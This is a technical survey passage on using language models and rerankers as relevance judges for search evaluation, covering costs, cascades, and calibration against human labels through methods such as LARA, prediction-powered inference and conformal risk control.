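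If a provider cached all the instructions, Astra's input for TREC 2020 would cost about $8 instead of $33, nearly as little as with batches of 30. However, providers generally cache only prompts above a minimum length, and UMBRELA's 290 tokens may be too few. The instructions must also come before the passage, because caching applies only to identical text at the start of each prompt.

Shortening the documents is riskier, because a summary can drop the sentence that answers the query. Mohtadi and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise each passage in about 80 or 120 tokens and then judged the summaries with the UMBRELA prompt.

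With GPT-4o as the judge, replacing full passages with 80-token summaries did almost no harm. GPT-4o's weighted kappa against the assessors on TREC 2024 was 0.493 with either. Tau for nDCG@10 rose from 0.892 to 0.922 on TREC 2019 and stayed at about 0.94 on TREC 2020. The ranking of the best systems changed more, with a measure that gives most weight to the top of the ranking falling from 0.792 to 0.698 on TREC 2020.

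Llama 3.1 8B was much less predictable. On TREC 2020, its tau for mean average precision was 0.738 with full passages, 0.599 with 80-token summaries and 0.917 with 120-token summaries. Because the result changes so much with summary length, the method is not safe to use on a small model.

The savings from using summaries are also smaller than they look. Mohtadi and colleagues estimate that judging all 108,479 pairs in the TREC 2024 release would cost $102 with full passages and $23 with 80-token summaries, but those estimates appear to cover only the passage text. With the instructions included, the judge would read about 71 million tokens with full passages and 41 million with summaries, a saving of 42% rather than 77%.

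Writing the summaries also costs money. For each one, the model reads the full passage and produces about 85 tokens at the output price. At the usual five-to-one ratio of output to input prices, that costs as much as reading roughly 790 tokens, and each judgment made from the summary saves about 276. A summary therefore pays for itself only on its third use, or later if the summariser's own instructions are long. On the same collection, judging full passages in batches of 30 would take about 373 tokens per label, slightly fewer than judging summaries one at a time, and would require no summaries. Summaries make more sense for long documents that a team will judge many times, against many queries or with several models.

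### Rerankers as judges

A reranker already does most of a judge's work, because it reads a query and a document and returns a score. Meng and colleagues turned eight of them, with between 220 million and 32 billion parameters, into judges in two ways. monoT5 and Rank1 answer "true" or "false", so a program can simply use the answer as the label. RankLLaMA returns only a number, which needs a threshold $t$:

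$$\text{label}(q,d)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s(q,d)\ge t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $s(q,d)$ is the reranker's score for document $d$ and query $q$. Meng and colleagues chose $t$ by finding the value that worked best on one TREC collection and applying it to another, for example from 2019 to 2020 and vice versa. The table gives two-grade kappa against the assessors, with thresholds for the three rerankers.

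| Judge | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMBRELA with GPT-4o | 0.499 | 0.450 | 0.492 | 0.421 | 0.418 |
| Rank1, 7 billion parameters | 0.443 | 0.455 | 0.482 | 0.430 | 0.386 |
| RankLLaMA, 13 billion | 0.407 | 0.340 | 0.360 | 0.260 | 0.314 |
| monoT5, 3 billion | 0.391 | 0.364 | 0.273 | 0.273 | 0.336 |

Meng and colleagues report that rerankers did better than UMBRELA in around 40% to 50% of cases. That is true if each case is one collection and one metric, and only the best reranker in each case is counted. On kappa, at least one reranker matched or beat UMBRELA on two of the five collections. But someone choosing a judge has to pick a reranker in advance, and individual rerankers matched or beat UMBRELA's kappa in only 7 of 70 comparisons, all with Rank1.

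Rank1 is a serious alternative, though. On the 2022 and 2023 collections, all three of its sizes matched the assessors' ranking of search systems by mean average precision more closely than UMBRELA did (tau of 0.89 to 0.91 against 0.849 in 2023). Its smallest version agreed with the assessors about as well as its largest, so there is little reason to use more than 7 billion parameters. But Rank1 reasons before it answers, which offsets part of the saving.

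The threshold causes problems for the other two families. RankLLaMA's scores have no fixed range. For its larger version, the best threshold for ranking systems by MRR@10 was about 5 on TREC 2022 and about 0 on TREC 2023. Rank1's scores nearly all lie close to 0 or 1, so almost any threshold gives the same labels. Setting a threshold for a reranker with spread-out scores requires human labels from the collection being judged. Thresholding also gives only yes-or-no labels, and a reranker used as a judge favours search systems from its own family.

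### Small decision models

Decision models, which write no text, are the cheapest option. TypeSafe's Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens and Perplexity's Decider costs $0.02, with no charge for output. At these prices, the TREC 2020 labels would cost 17 cents with Jev and 8 cents with Decider.

*Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* tests Jev on four collections. Kappa in the table penalises large errors more than small ones, and tau measures agreement between rankings of 15 or 16 search systems by nDCG@10.

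| Collection | Who made the reference labels | Same label | Weighted kappa | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quati (web passages) | language models | 52.9% | 0.68 | – |
| JurisTCU (case law) | language models, reviewed by an expert | 64.3% | 0.82 | – |
| NormasTCU (regulations) | up to four experts | 54.8% | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Ulysses-RFCorpus (bills) | one expert | 64.9% | 0.65 | 0.93 |

The two highest kappas, 0.82 and 0.68, come from collections where language models wrote the reference labels, so they partly measure how much Jev resembles other models. Jev agrees less with experts. On NormasTCU its kappa was 0.52, just below the range of 0.55 to 0.73 between pairs of human annotators. Even so, its ranking of systems was as close to the experts' ranking as that of the best of the six larger model judges tested on the same collection.

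Jev's strictness also changes between collections. On NormasTCU it graded 283 documents too high and 84 too low, while on Ulysses-RFCorpus it graded 1,265 too high and 1,618 too low. On Quati it gave the top grade to only 9 of the 188 passages that should have received it. A correction estimated on one collection would have made the labels worse on another.

The cost difference between a decision model and an ordinary judge is larger than their list prices suggest. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared the two on 5,003 judgments of essays, chatbot replies and similar texts, which are not retrieval tasks. The whole run cost about six cents with Jev, the decision model, and 29 times as much with GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna's input price, $0.20 per million tokens according to OpenAI's *Advancing the price performance frontier with GPT-5.6*, was less than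 five times Jev's. The rest of the gap came from Luna's output tokens and from processing the instructions again for every criterion. When Luna judged all the criteria in one call, its run cost 16 times as much as Jev's.

Accuracy did not consistently rise with price. Across 27 comparisons with three inexpensive language models, Jev was significantly more accurate in four and significantly less accurate in four. The Decider was more accurate in eight and less accurate in five.

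### Cascades and pipelines

In a cascade, a cheap judge labels everything and passes its doubtful cases to a stronger one. The average cost per case is $c_1+f\,c_2$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the costs per label of the cheap and strong judges and $f$ is the share of cases passed on. With Jev first and 30% of the TREC 2020 passages passed to Astra, the total would be about $11 instead of $37.

This works only if the cheap judge's confidence scores show when it is likely to be wrong. The label probabilities of the small open models that Yu and colleagues tested were almost useless for this. Rao and Callison-Burch found better signals in decision models. On six of their seven sets of graded judgments, Jev's confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 57% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On the seventh set, learners' essays, it did no better than chance.

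With Jev as the first judge, their cascades matched the accuracy of the best language model judge at less than half the cost on seven of nine test sets, but on only four when the language models judged all criteria in one call. The cascades hardly improved accuracy. With inexpensive fallback judges, none beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even when the researchers used the correct answers to choose the confidence cut-off.

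Shared errors explain much of this. A cascade can beat its strong judge only on cases where the cheap judge is right and the strong one would have been wrong. When Jev was wrong and most confident, the language models repeated its wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. The cascade keeps these cases, but sending them on would seldom have helped. Rao and Callison-Burch did not test retrieved documents. Language models also share errors about relevance, so a cascade of relevance judges will probably save money but be no more accurate than its strong judge.

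*Multi-stage Large Language Model Pipelines Can Outperform GPT-4o in Relevance Assessment* (Schnabel, Scholer and colleagues, 2025) splits judging into stages with different prompts and models. *When Do LLMs Actually Help?* (2026) describes the design as a yes-or-no filter followed by finer grading. One version cost about $0.20 per million input tokens and raised Krippendorff's alpha by 18.4% over GPT-4o mini. It also beat GPT-4o, which then cost $5 per million. Using the pipeline with GPT-4o itself raised alpha by 9.7%. Both gains are relative, so an 18.4% gain would raise an alpha of 0.40 to 0.47.

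A filter saves the most money when few documents are relevant. If Luna removed exactly the TREC 2020 passages that people graded 0, Astra would grade only 3,606 of the 11,386, for a total of about $12. If Luna let through 40% of the irrelevant passages, as a lenient model easily might, the total would be $22.50. Removing a relevant passage is the worse error, because later stages can't recover it. Filtering also doesn't guarantee better labels. In the LLMJudge challenge, the GPT-4o judge with a relevance filter agreed with the assessors less closely than plain UMBRELA did.

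### Error removed per dollar

The remedies for noise and position bias all need more model calls. Shuffling helps only if the judge reads each document several times, pairwise judging needs each pair in both orders, and panels need several models. Whether a remedy is worthwhile therefore depends on how much error it removes compared with other ways of spending the same money.

The table shows how well GPT-4o's average labels ranked 90 passages per query in the experiments of Korikov and colleagues, as nDCG@10 in percent.

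| How GPT-4o judged | Calls per query | Legal search | TREC 2019 | TREC Covid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per call, once | 90 | 44.9 | 69.8 | 78.9 |
| One per call, 15 times | 1,350 | 46.8 | 73.6 | 80.1 |
| Shuffled batches of 30, once | 3 | 43.8 | 70.7 | 79.8 |
| Shuffled batches of 30, 15 times | 45 | 51.3 | 76.3 | 86.1 |

On the legal queries, repeating the one-at-a-time calls took 1,260 extra calls and gained 1.9 points, while repeating the batches took 42 extra calls and gained 7.5 points. The batches gained about 120 times as much per extra call, but this overstates their advantage because a call with 30 passages is much longer. If the passages have 360 tokens each, the batches gained about seven times as much per token.

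The result depends on the model. With Claude Sonnet 3 on the same legal queries, 15 rounds of shuffled batches scored 41.3, slightly below the 41.8 from reading each passage once on its own. On TREC 2019, switching from single readings to shuffled batches raised Sonnet's score from 66.4 to 71.9.

Each additional repeat also helps less than the one before, and five calls may be too many for a simple task. In *When Do LLMs Actually Help?*, a study of data-quality labels outside retrieval, taking a majority vote over five runs added cost for little or no gain.

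For the price of one Astra pass over TREC 2020, a team could run Luna about 80 times. Whether it should depends on errors that repetition can't remove. Say the cheap judge has a lasting error of 0.6 grades on a typical document and noise of 0.5, and the flagship has 0.4 of each. The expected squared error is then

$$0.6^2+\frac{0.5^2}{80}\approx 0.36 \qquad\text{against}\qquad 0.4^2+0.4^2=0.32$$

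so the flagship's single pass beats 80 passes of the cheap model. If the two had the same lasting error of 0.4, the cheap model would win by 0.16 to 0.32. Only human labels can tell a team which case it is in. At $1.25 to $2.50 each, 200 of them would cost $250 to $500, less than 15 passes of the flagship over the collection.

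## Calibrating a judge against a small set of human labels

A team with a few hundred human labels can use them to calibrate a judge in two ways. It can correct the judge's labels so that each document's grade is closer to the one a person would give, which suits a team building a test collection for others to reuse. Or it can leave the judge's labels as they are and correct the search system's score calculated from them, which suits a team that only wants to know how good its system is. Correcting the score can work even when many individual labels stay wrong.

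### Moving the cut-off

The simplest correction changes a judge's strictness. Suppose people label 200 documents that the judge has already graded.

| Judge's label | Documents | Average human grade |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 60 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 50 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 30 | 2.0 |

The judge's average label is 1.25 and the human average is 0.70. To correct this, a program can replace each of the judge's labels with the average human label for the documents that received it. A 3 becomes 2.0 and a 2 becomes 1.0, and the overall average then matches the human average. For yes-or-no labels, the program moves the cut-off for relevance instead. If people called 15% of these documents relevant, counting only the judge's 3s as relevant gives the same share.

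Estimating the average gap between a judge's grades and human grades takes few labels. If the gap has a standard deviation of 0.8 grades across documents, 200 labels give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.06 grades. The documents should come from many queries, because a judge that misreads a query will make similar errors on all its documents.

The correction can change which system wins. In the earlier example of a lenient judge, the system with the exact answer (3, 0, 0) lost to the one with three loosely related passages (1, 1, 1). Turning the judge's 1s back into 0s and its 2s into 1s makes the system with the exact answer win. Moving the passing score also raised kappa for the lenient judge of conference papers.

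The correction cannot improve discrimination, because it gives every document with the same judge label the same new value. In the table, the 30 documents labelled 3 all become 2.0, although some may deserve a 3 and others a 0. If the judge put a useless document above a good one, the useless document stays above it or, at best, ties with it.

A judge that returns only whole grades from 0 to 3 allows only three cut-offs. Averaging grades over repeated calls, or using the model's probabilities, gives finer scores. A common way to correct these scores is isotonic regression, which fits the human labels as closely as possible with a curve that never falls as the judge's score rises.

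### One classifier per query

A single cut-off treats all queries alike. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* instead trains a separate judge for each query on labels from the one assessor who handled it. The method keeps the weights of the reranker monoT5 fixed and fits an adapter, a small set of additional weights, for each query. The overfitting is deliberate, because each classifier needs to work only for its own query.

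The main test used the TREC 2020 collection. The table compares the resulting rankings of search systems with those from the full human labels. It gives Spearman's rank correlation (1 for identical rankings), computed for each query and then averaged. The last column is Krippendorff's alpha between the automatic and human labels.

| Source of the automatic labels | nDCG@10 | nDCG@50 | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
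| Every unlabelled document counts as irrelevant | 0.33 | 0.49 | −0.34 |
| GPT-4o with the UMBRELA prompt | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-Next, UMBRELA prompt and eight labelled examples | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| Classifiers trained on 64 labels per query | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Classifiers trained on 128 labels per query | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Classifiers trained on 256 labels per query | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.88 |

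The classifiers have a clear advantage over the prompted judges at 50 results, but their advantage at ten is doubtful. For nDCG@10, the classifiers trained on 128 or 192 labels were not significantly better than any of the four best prompted judges. Those trained on 64 labels beat two of the four, and those trained on 256 beat three.

The figures for 256 labels probably overstate how well the method works. The TREC 2020 collection has only about 211 labels per query, so for a typical query a training set of 256 would use them all, leaving no unseen documents to test on. The system rankings also use the human labels from the training set. The row for 64 labels is therefore the safest to rely on.

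Simply showing a judge some human labels helped less. Each prompt included four relevant and four irrelevant documents for the same query. With one prompt, Qwen3-Next's alpha rose from 0.55 to 0.58, but Ministral 3's fell from 0.49 to 0.32.

The classifiers work best on text similar to monoT5's training data. On the two web collections, nearly all the documents they classified as relevant had also been labeled relevant by humans. On Robust04, an older collection of news articles, this was true of 70% to 75%. The tests excluded queries with few relevant documents, which give a classifier little to learn from.

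The method is expensive for a new collection. Sixty-four labels for each of 54 queries make 3,456 labels, or about $4,300 to $8,600 at the earlier estimate of $1.25 to $2.50 each, and every additional query needs another 64. The method suits a collection better if it already has human labels and lacks them only for documents that newer systems find. Filling in the missing labels means rescoring the older systems too, because scores from before and after the change are not comparable.

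### Choosing which documents people label

If people can label only some of the documents, they should choose the ones where a human label is most likely to correct an error. *LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments* (Takehi et al., 2024) presents a method for this called LARA.

An obvious plan is to send people the documents on which the model is least certain. The difficulty is that the model's probabilities can be biased. Suppose a lenient model gives one document an 80% probability of being relevant and another 55%. If people accept half of the documents the model puts at 80%, and only a tenth of those it puts at 55%, then the document at 80% is the real toss-up. LARA therefore corrects the probabilities as it goes:

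1. The model gives every document a probability for each grade.
2. A person labels the document with the smallest margin between its two most probable grades.
3. A logistic regression, trained on all the human labels so far, converts the model's probabilities into estimates of how often people choose each grade.
4. The program recalculates the margins and picks the next document, until the budget runs out.
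5. Every remaining document gets its most probable grade after the correction.

Takehi and Sakai tested LARA with Llama 3.1 70B on four older TREC collections. They treated only part of the human labels as available and compared the resulting ranking of systems with the ranking from all the labels. The table gives Kendall's tau between the two rankings on TREC-8, which has 86,829 labels and 131 systems, with systems scored by mean average precision. In the "People only" column, people labelled the top documents of every run until the budget ran out.

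| Human labels | People only | Model, with people checking its least certain labels | LARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 | 0.547 | 0.789 | 0.845 |
| 1,357 | 0.699 | 0.794 | 0.882 |
| 10,854 | 0.913 | 0.847 | 0.925 |
| 43,415 | 0.982 | 0.912 | 0.977 |

The model alone reached 0.788, and checking its least certain labels without correcting its probabilities barely improved on that until the number of human labels was large. Most of the improvement came from the correction, which also reduced the worst individual errors. With the model's labels alone, one system fell 99 places below its true rank. LARA cut the largest fall to 50 places with 1,357 human labels and to 20 with 5,427.

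LARA had much less room to improve on Robust04, where the model alone had a tau of 0.948 on nDCG. LARA raised it to 0.951 with 4,866 human labels and to 0.968 with 38,924. The difference may come from the metric as well as the collection, since rankings were also more stable under nDCG than under mean average precision in earlier comparisons.

Even with calibration, a small model needed many human labels to match a larger one. On TREC-7, Llama 3.1 8B reached a tau of 0.578 alone and 0.737 with LARA and about 1,250 human labels. It needed about 20,000 labels to reach 0.859, roughly what the 70-billion-parameter model achieved without any human labels (0.861).

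Better prompt wording can also raise tau as much as hundreds of human labels do, but nobody knows in advance which wording is better. On TREC-8, a prompt based on Bing's raised the uncalibrated tau from 0.788 to 0.871, about as much as LARA gained from 678 human labels with the plain prompt. On TREC-7, the same prompt lowered tau slightly, from 0.861 to 0.846.

LARA depends on probabilities that rise, at least roughly, with real relevance. The probabilities from the small models that Yu and colleagues tested gave almost no such signal, and a logistic regression cannot create it. Following LARA's order strictly would make TREC's assessors wait for one another, but splitting the budget evenly between queries worked just as well and lets each assessor work alone.

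### Correcting the score

A team that only needs a system's average score can estimate the judge's average error from the human labels and subtract it. Prediction-powered inference (Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) does this and also gives a confidence interval. *Reliable Confidence Intervals for Information Retrieval Evaluation Using Generative A.I.* (Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues, 2024) applies it to search.

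Let $\hat U(q)$ be the system's score on query $q$ from the model's labels and $U(q)$ its score from human labels. The model labels all $N$ queries and people label $n$ of them, chosen at random. The estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat U(q_i)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[U(q_i)-\hat U(q_i)\big]$$

This is the average score from the model's labels plus the average human-minus-model error on the queries that people labelled. The 95% confidence interval is

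$$\hat\theta\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{model}}^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{error}}^2}{n}}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{model}}$ is the standard deviation of the model-based scores between queries and $\sigma_{\text{error}}$ is the standard deviation of the human-minus-model errors.

Suppose the metric is P@10. Over 1,000 queries the model-based average is 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.20. People label the top ten for 50 of the queries, and the average error there is −0.12, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The corrected estimate is 0.70 − 0.12 = 0.58, and the interval is

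$$\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.20^2}{1000}+\frac{0.15^2}{50}}=\pm0.043$$

If the human scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, the 50 labelled queries alone give ±0.069. Without the model, people would have to label about 128 queries to reach ±0.043. Using the model's labels therefore avoids human labelling of 78 queries, or 780 labels, which would cost roughly $1,000 to $2,000.

The correction removes any constant error, so a judge that overrates every query by exactly 0.12 is as useful as one that is right on average. Only variation in the error from query to query widens the interval. A team choosing a judge for this purpose should therefore prefer one with steady errors over one that matches people's strictness on average.

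Adding more model labels soon stops narrowing the interval. In the example, an unlimited number of model-labelled queries would shrink it only from ±0.043 to ±0.042, while doubling the human-labelled queries to 100 would shrink it to ±0.032.

The same formula works for the difference between two systems, which removes a judge's bias toward one system as well as its leniency. Suppose the judge scores system A 0.05 above system B, but overstates A's lead by 0.04 on average on the labelled queries. The corrected lead is 0.01. If the differences vary as much as the scores did in the example, the interval is again ±0.043, so the lead is no longer significant. This correction requires human labels for both systems' documents.

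P@10 and DCG@10 are convenient here because they need labels only for the top ten documents. nDCG depends on the best possible list, so people would also have to find the best documents elsewhere in the collection.

### When the model's labels make the estimate worse

If the errors in the example varied between queries with a standard deviation of 0.30 instead of 0.15, the interval would widen to ±0.084. The human labels alone give ±0.069, so the team would do better to ignore the model.

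Power tuning avoids this by giving the model's labels a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\bar U_n+\lambda\left(\bar{\hat U}_N-\bar{\hat U}_n\right)$$

Here $\bar U_n$ is the average human score on the labelled queries, and the bracket is the difference between the model-based average on all queries and on the labelled ones. At $\lambda=0$ the estimate uses human labels alone, and at $\lambda=1$ it is the untuned estimate. The best weight rises with the correlation between the model-based and human scores. When the errors have a standard deviation of 0.15, the correlation is 0.8, the best weight is 0.95 and the interval stays at ±0.043. When the standard deviation is 0.30, the correlation is only 0.125, the best weight is 0.15 and the interval returns to ±0.069. *Towards a rigorous evaluation of RAG systems* (2025), which tests chatbots that look up sources, adopts power tuning for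 this reason.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the estimate is exactly unbiased only if the weight does not depend on the human labels. Teams usually estimate the weight from those labels, so with a few dozen queries the confidence interval will be slightly too narrow.

An older correction works through the judge's error rates. Let $q_1$ be the share of truly relevant documents that the judge calls relevant, $q_0$ the share of irrelevant ones that it calls irrelevant, and $p$ the share of all documents that it calls relevant. The true share of relevant documents is then

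$$\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses these two error rates to correct scores and compute confidence intervals. The judge in the first worked example on kappa labeled 40 of 100 documents relevant, including 18 of the 20 that were relevant, and rejected 58 of the 80 irrelevant ones. The formula gives (0.40 + 0.725 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.725 − 1) = 0.20, which is the true share of relevant documents.

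It is also noisy, because it divides by a number that shrinks as the judge gets worse. For a judge that is right on 60% of each kind of document, the divisor is 0.2, so sampling error in the numerator grows fivefold. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has lower variance in large samples. The table applies their formulas to the judge above, with 100 human labels on randomly chosen documents and enough model labels to make their sampling error negligible.

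| Method | 95% interval around a true share of 20% |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±7.8 points |
| Correction by error rates | ±13.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, untuned | ±8.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, power-tuned | ±6.7 points |

Only the tuned method beats using the human labels alone, and its gain is equivalent to about 35 extra labels. The judge's kappa of 0.45 is close to UMBRELA's on two grades, so a judge like this is unlikely to replace most of a team's human labels for estimating the share of relevant documents. The judge helps more when it predicts whole-query scores well, as in the P@10 example, because some of its errors on single documents cancel within a query.

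### Tests on product search

*PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) applies power-tuned inference to product search at Amazon. People and models label individual products, but the metric, precision among the top four results, is computed per query. *PRECISE* therefore converts the model's probabilities into an expected precision by summing over every possible combination of relevant and irrelevant results. For this metric, the sum always equals the average of the four probabilities, so a program can compute that average instead.

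In one paper, researchers repeatedly drew 30 human-labelled queries from a public set of shopping queries and added 60,000 queries that Claude 3 Sonnet had judged. The standard error of the estimated precision fell from 4.45 to 3.50 points. Another table in the paper gives 4.45 rather than 3.50 for what appears to be the same setting, so the size of the gain is uncertain. If 3.50 is right, adding the model's labels reduced the error about as much as labelling 18 more queries by hand would have.

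Judging 60,000 queries with Sonnet cost $946, which was expensive for what the labels added. By comparison, 18 queries with four products each need 72 human labels, which would cost $90 to $180 at the earlier estimate. Divekar and Majumder found that 3,000 model-judged queries did nearly as well as 60,000, and judging 3,000 with Sonnet would cost about $47. They conclude that beyond about 100 model-judged queries for each human-judged one, the money is better spent on human labels.

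They also report a lower bias with the cheaper Claude 3 Haiku (0.29 points) than with Sonnet (0.70) or human labels alone (1.04). These differences are within the noise, because with a standard error of 4.45 points, the average of their 50 random draws varies by about 0.6 points by chance.

The method was then used to choose between the existing search in an Amazon shopping app in India and two versions that used a language model to rewrite queries, many of which mixed Hindi and English. Experts spent two hours labelling results for 100 queries, and the judge model labelled results for another 8,400. The corrected estimates put one rewriting prompt ahead, and a live test later confirmed the choice. Daily sales rose by 4.07% with that prompt and by 1.74% with the other.

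This is weaker support than it seems. The two prompts differed by less than a point in precision among the top four results, too little for 100 human-labelled queries to separate them reliably. The estimates slightly favoured the other prompt on the first result and the first two. The human labels alone also ranked the prompts correctly on the top four. The estimates had put both prompts about four to five points ahead of the old search, though, and the live test confirmed that both were better.

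### Conformal risk control

Prediction-powered inference gives one interval for the average over all queries, so it doesn't show how far to trust the score on a single query. Oosterhuis and colleagues built a method for that using conformal risk control, a general technique that widens a prediction until it fails no more often than a chosen rate on labelled examples. Their method has five steps.

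1. **Get probabilities.** The model gives each document a probability for each grade. Suppose one document gets 50% for grade 0, 20% for grade 1, 20% for grade 2 and 10% for grade 3. Its expected grade is 0.9.
2. **Shift them up and down.** For an optimistic version, remove some probability, say 0.3, from the lowest grades and rescale the rest to add up to 1. The expected grade rises to 1.29. For a pessimistic version, remove 0.3 from the highest grades, and it falls to 0.29.
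3. **Pass the shift through to the metric.** Apply the same shift to every document and recompute the system's score. This gives an upper and a lower score.
4. **Tune the shifts on labelled queries.** Find the smallest upward shift for which the human score lies above the upper score in no more than about 2.5% of samples of labelled queries. Do the same for the lower score.
5. **Apply the tuned shifts** to the queries without human labels. The range between the two scores is the 95% interval.

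The shift changes a document's expected grade much more when the model is uncertain about the grade than when it is confident. If the model gives grade 0 a probability of 97% and each other grade 1%, the optimistic shift of 0.3 raises the expected grade only from 0.06 to 0.09. Queries with many uncertain documents therefore get wide intervals. If the judge consistently overrates documents, the tuning can also push both ends of the interval below the judge's own score.

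Oosterhuis and colleagues tested both methods on a keyword search, using the open model Flan-UL2 as the judge and queries from TREC 2019 to 2022 and Robust04. Without correction, the model's labels greatly overstated the quality of the search results. On the TREC 2019–2022 queries, the search had a DCG@10 of 12.93 by the model's labels and 8.25 by human labels. On Robust04, the figures were 4.32 and 2.71.

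They then checked how many labelled queries each method needed before its 95% interval contained the true score at least 95% of the time.

| Method | TREC 2019–2022 | Robust04 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | at least 40 | still just short at 100 |
| Prediction-powered inference | fewer than 20 | fewer than 40 |
| Conformal risk control | fewer than 30 | fewer than 50 |

Oosterhuis and colleagues say that both methods can work with "as few as 30" labelled queries. That holds for the TREC 2019–2022 queries but is optimistic for Robust04, so a team with a new collection should plan to label about 50 queries.

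Conformal risk control gave the narrowest intervals. Untuned prediction-powered inference gave wider intervals than human labels alone on the TREC 2019–2022 queries and about equally wide ones on Robust04, evidently because Flan-UL2's errors varied too much between queries for its predictions to help much. When the researchers corrupted the model's probabilities, both methods' intervals still contained the true score at least 95% of the time on average, but they grew wider. When the probabilities were closer to inverted than to the originals, the intervals were wider than those from human labels alone.

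For single queries, the conformal intervals were narrow when the model predicted a poor result and wide when it predicted a good one. A team could use them to find queries where a system has clearly failed, but less often to confirm that it succeeded.

The test covered one search system and one model. The method also needs a probability for every grade, but many language model services return only text. Oosterhuis and colleagues suggest asking such a model repeatedly and counting its answers. Decision models would be easier to use with this method.

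### When the correction stops holding

All these methods assume that the judge makes the same kinds of errors on labelled and unlabelled documents. The safest way to ensure this is to draw the labelled queries at random from those the score is meant to cover. LARA instead selects the documents on which the judge is least reliable, so the average error on its labelled documents is not the average error overall. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work on prediction-powered inference assumes random or otherwise fixed sampling, although newer versions allow for labels chosen along the way. A team with one labelling budget therefore has to decide whether it wants better labels or a trustworthy average before it picks the documents.

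Divekar (2026) warns in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* that the correction can fail if the queries change over time. In the P@10 example, suppose the labelled queries are old and the judge's average error on current ones is −0.20 instead of −0.12. The true score would be 0.50, but the estimate would still be 0.58 ± 0.043. More labels from the old queries would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

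A correction based on human labels from one collection may not suit another. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) found that nDCG@10 was higher with a judge's labels than with human labels, on average by 51% on a collection of financial questions, 17% on general questions and 0.1% on Covid research. Errors for individual systems on the Covid collection ranged from −17.5% to +8.5%, so a single correction would be wrong for some of them. A correction for one metric does not fit another either. On the financial questions, the judge's labels raised nDCG@10 but lowered recall@100 by 33% to 45%. Cut-offs have the same problem, as with the reranker thresholds that shifted between TREC years.

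An error estimate applies only to the model and prompt it was measured with. The human labels remain valid after a change of model, so the team can run the new judge on the labelled documents and recalculate the error at almost no cost. Correcting the new model's scores with the old model's error would be a mistake. Evaluating a new search system costs more because it will return documents that nobody has labelled. Labelling its top ten results for 50 queries takes up to 500 labels, or $625 to $1,250.

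If a team tunes its prompt or cut-off on the same labelled queries it uses for the correction, the judge will look better on those queries than on others, and the correction will be too small. Divekar and Majumder ran this risk by fitting their isotonic regression on the labelled set that supplied the correction. Using separate queries for tuning and correction removes the risk.

Calibration brings a judge closer to one set of human labels, including their mistakes. When a collection has only one or two labelled documents per query, a judge that finds other good ones looks lenient, and the correction will wrongly lower its scores for them. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation* found the largest excesses in nDCG@10 on collections of this kind. If the 2021 podcast labels were as unreliable as Mansour and colleagues suspect, calibrating to them would have made the models worse.

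Even careful assessors would produce different corrections. The corrected score is unbiased only with respect to the people who supplied the labels, and its interval accounts for the choice of queries but not the choice of assessor. If a second assessor labeled the same 50 queries in the P@10 example, the corrected score might be 0.64 instead of 0.58. That gap of 0.06 is larger than the margin of ±0.043, and more labels from the first assessor would not reveal it. A team can check for such a gap by having two people label some of the same queries and reporting both estimates.
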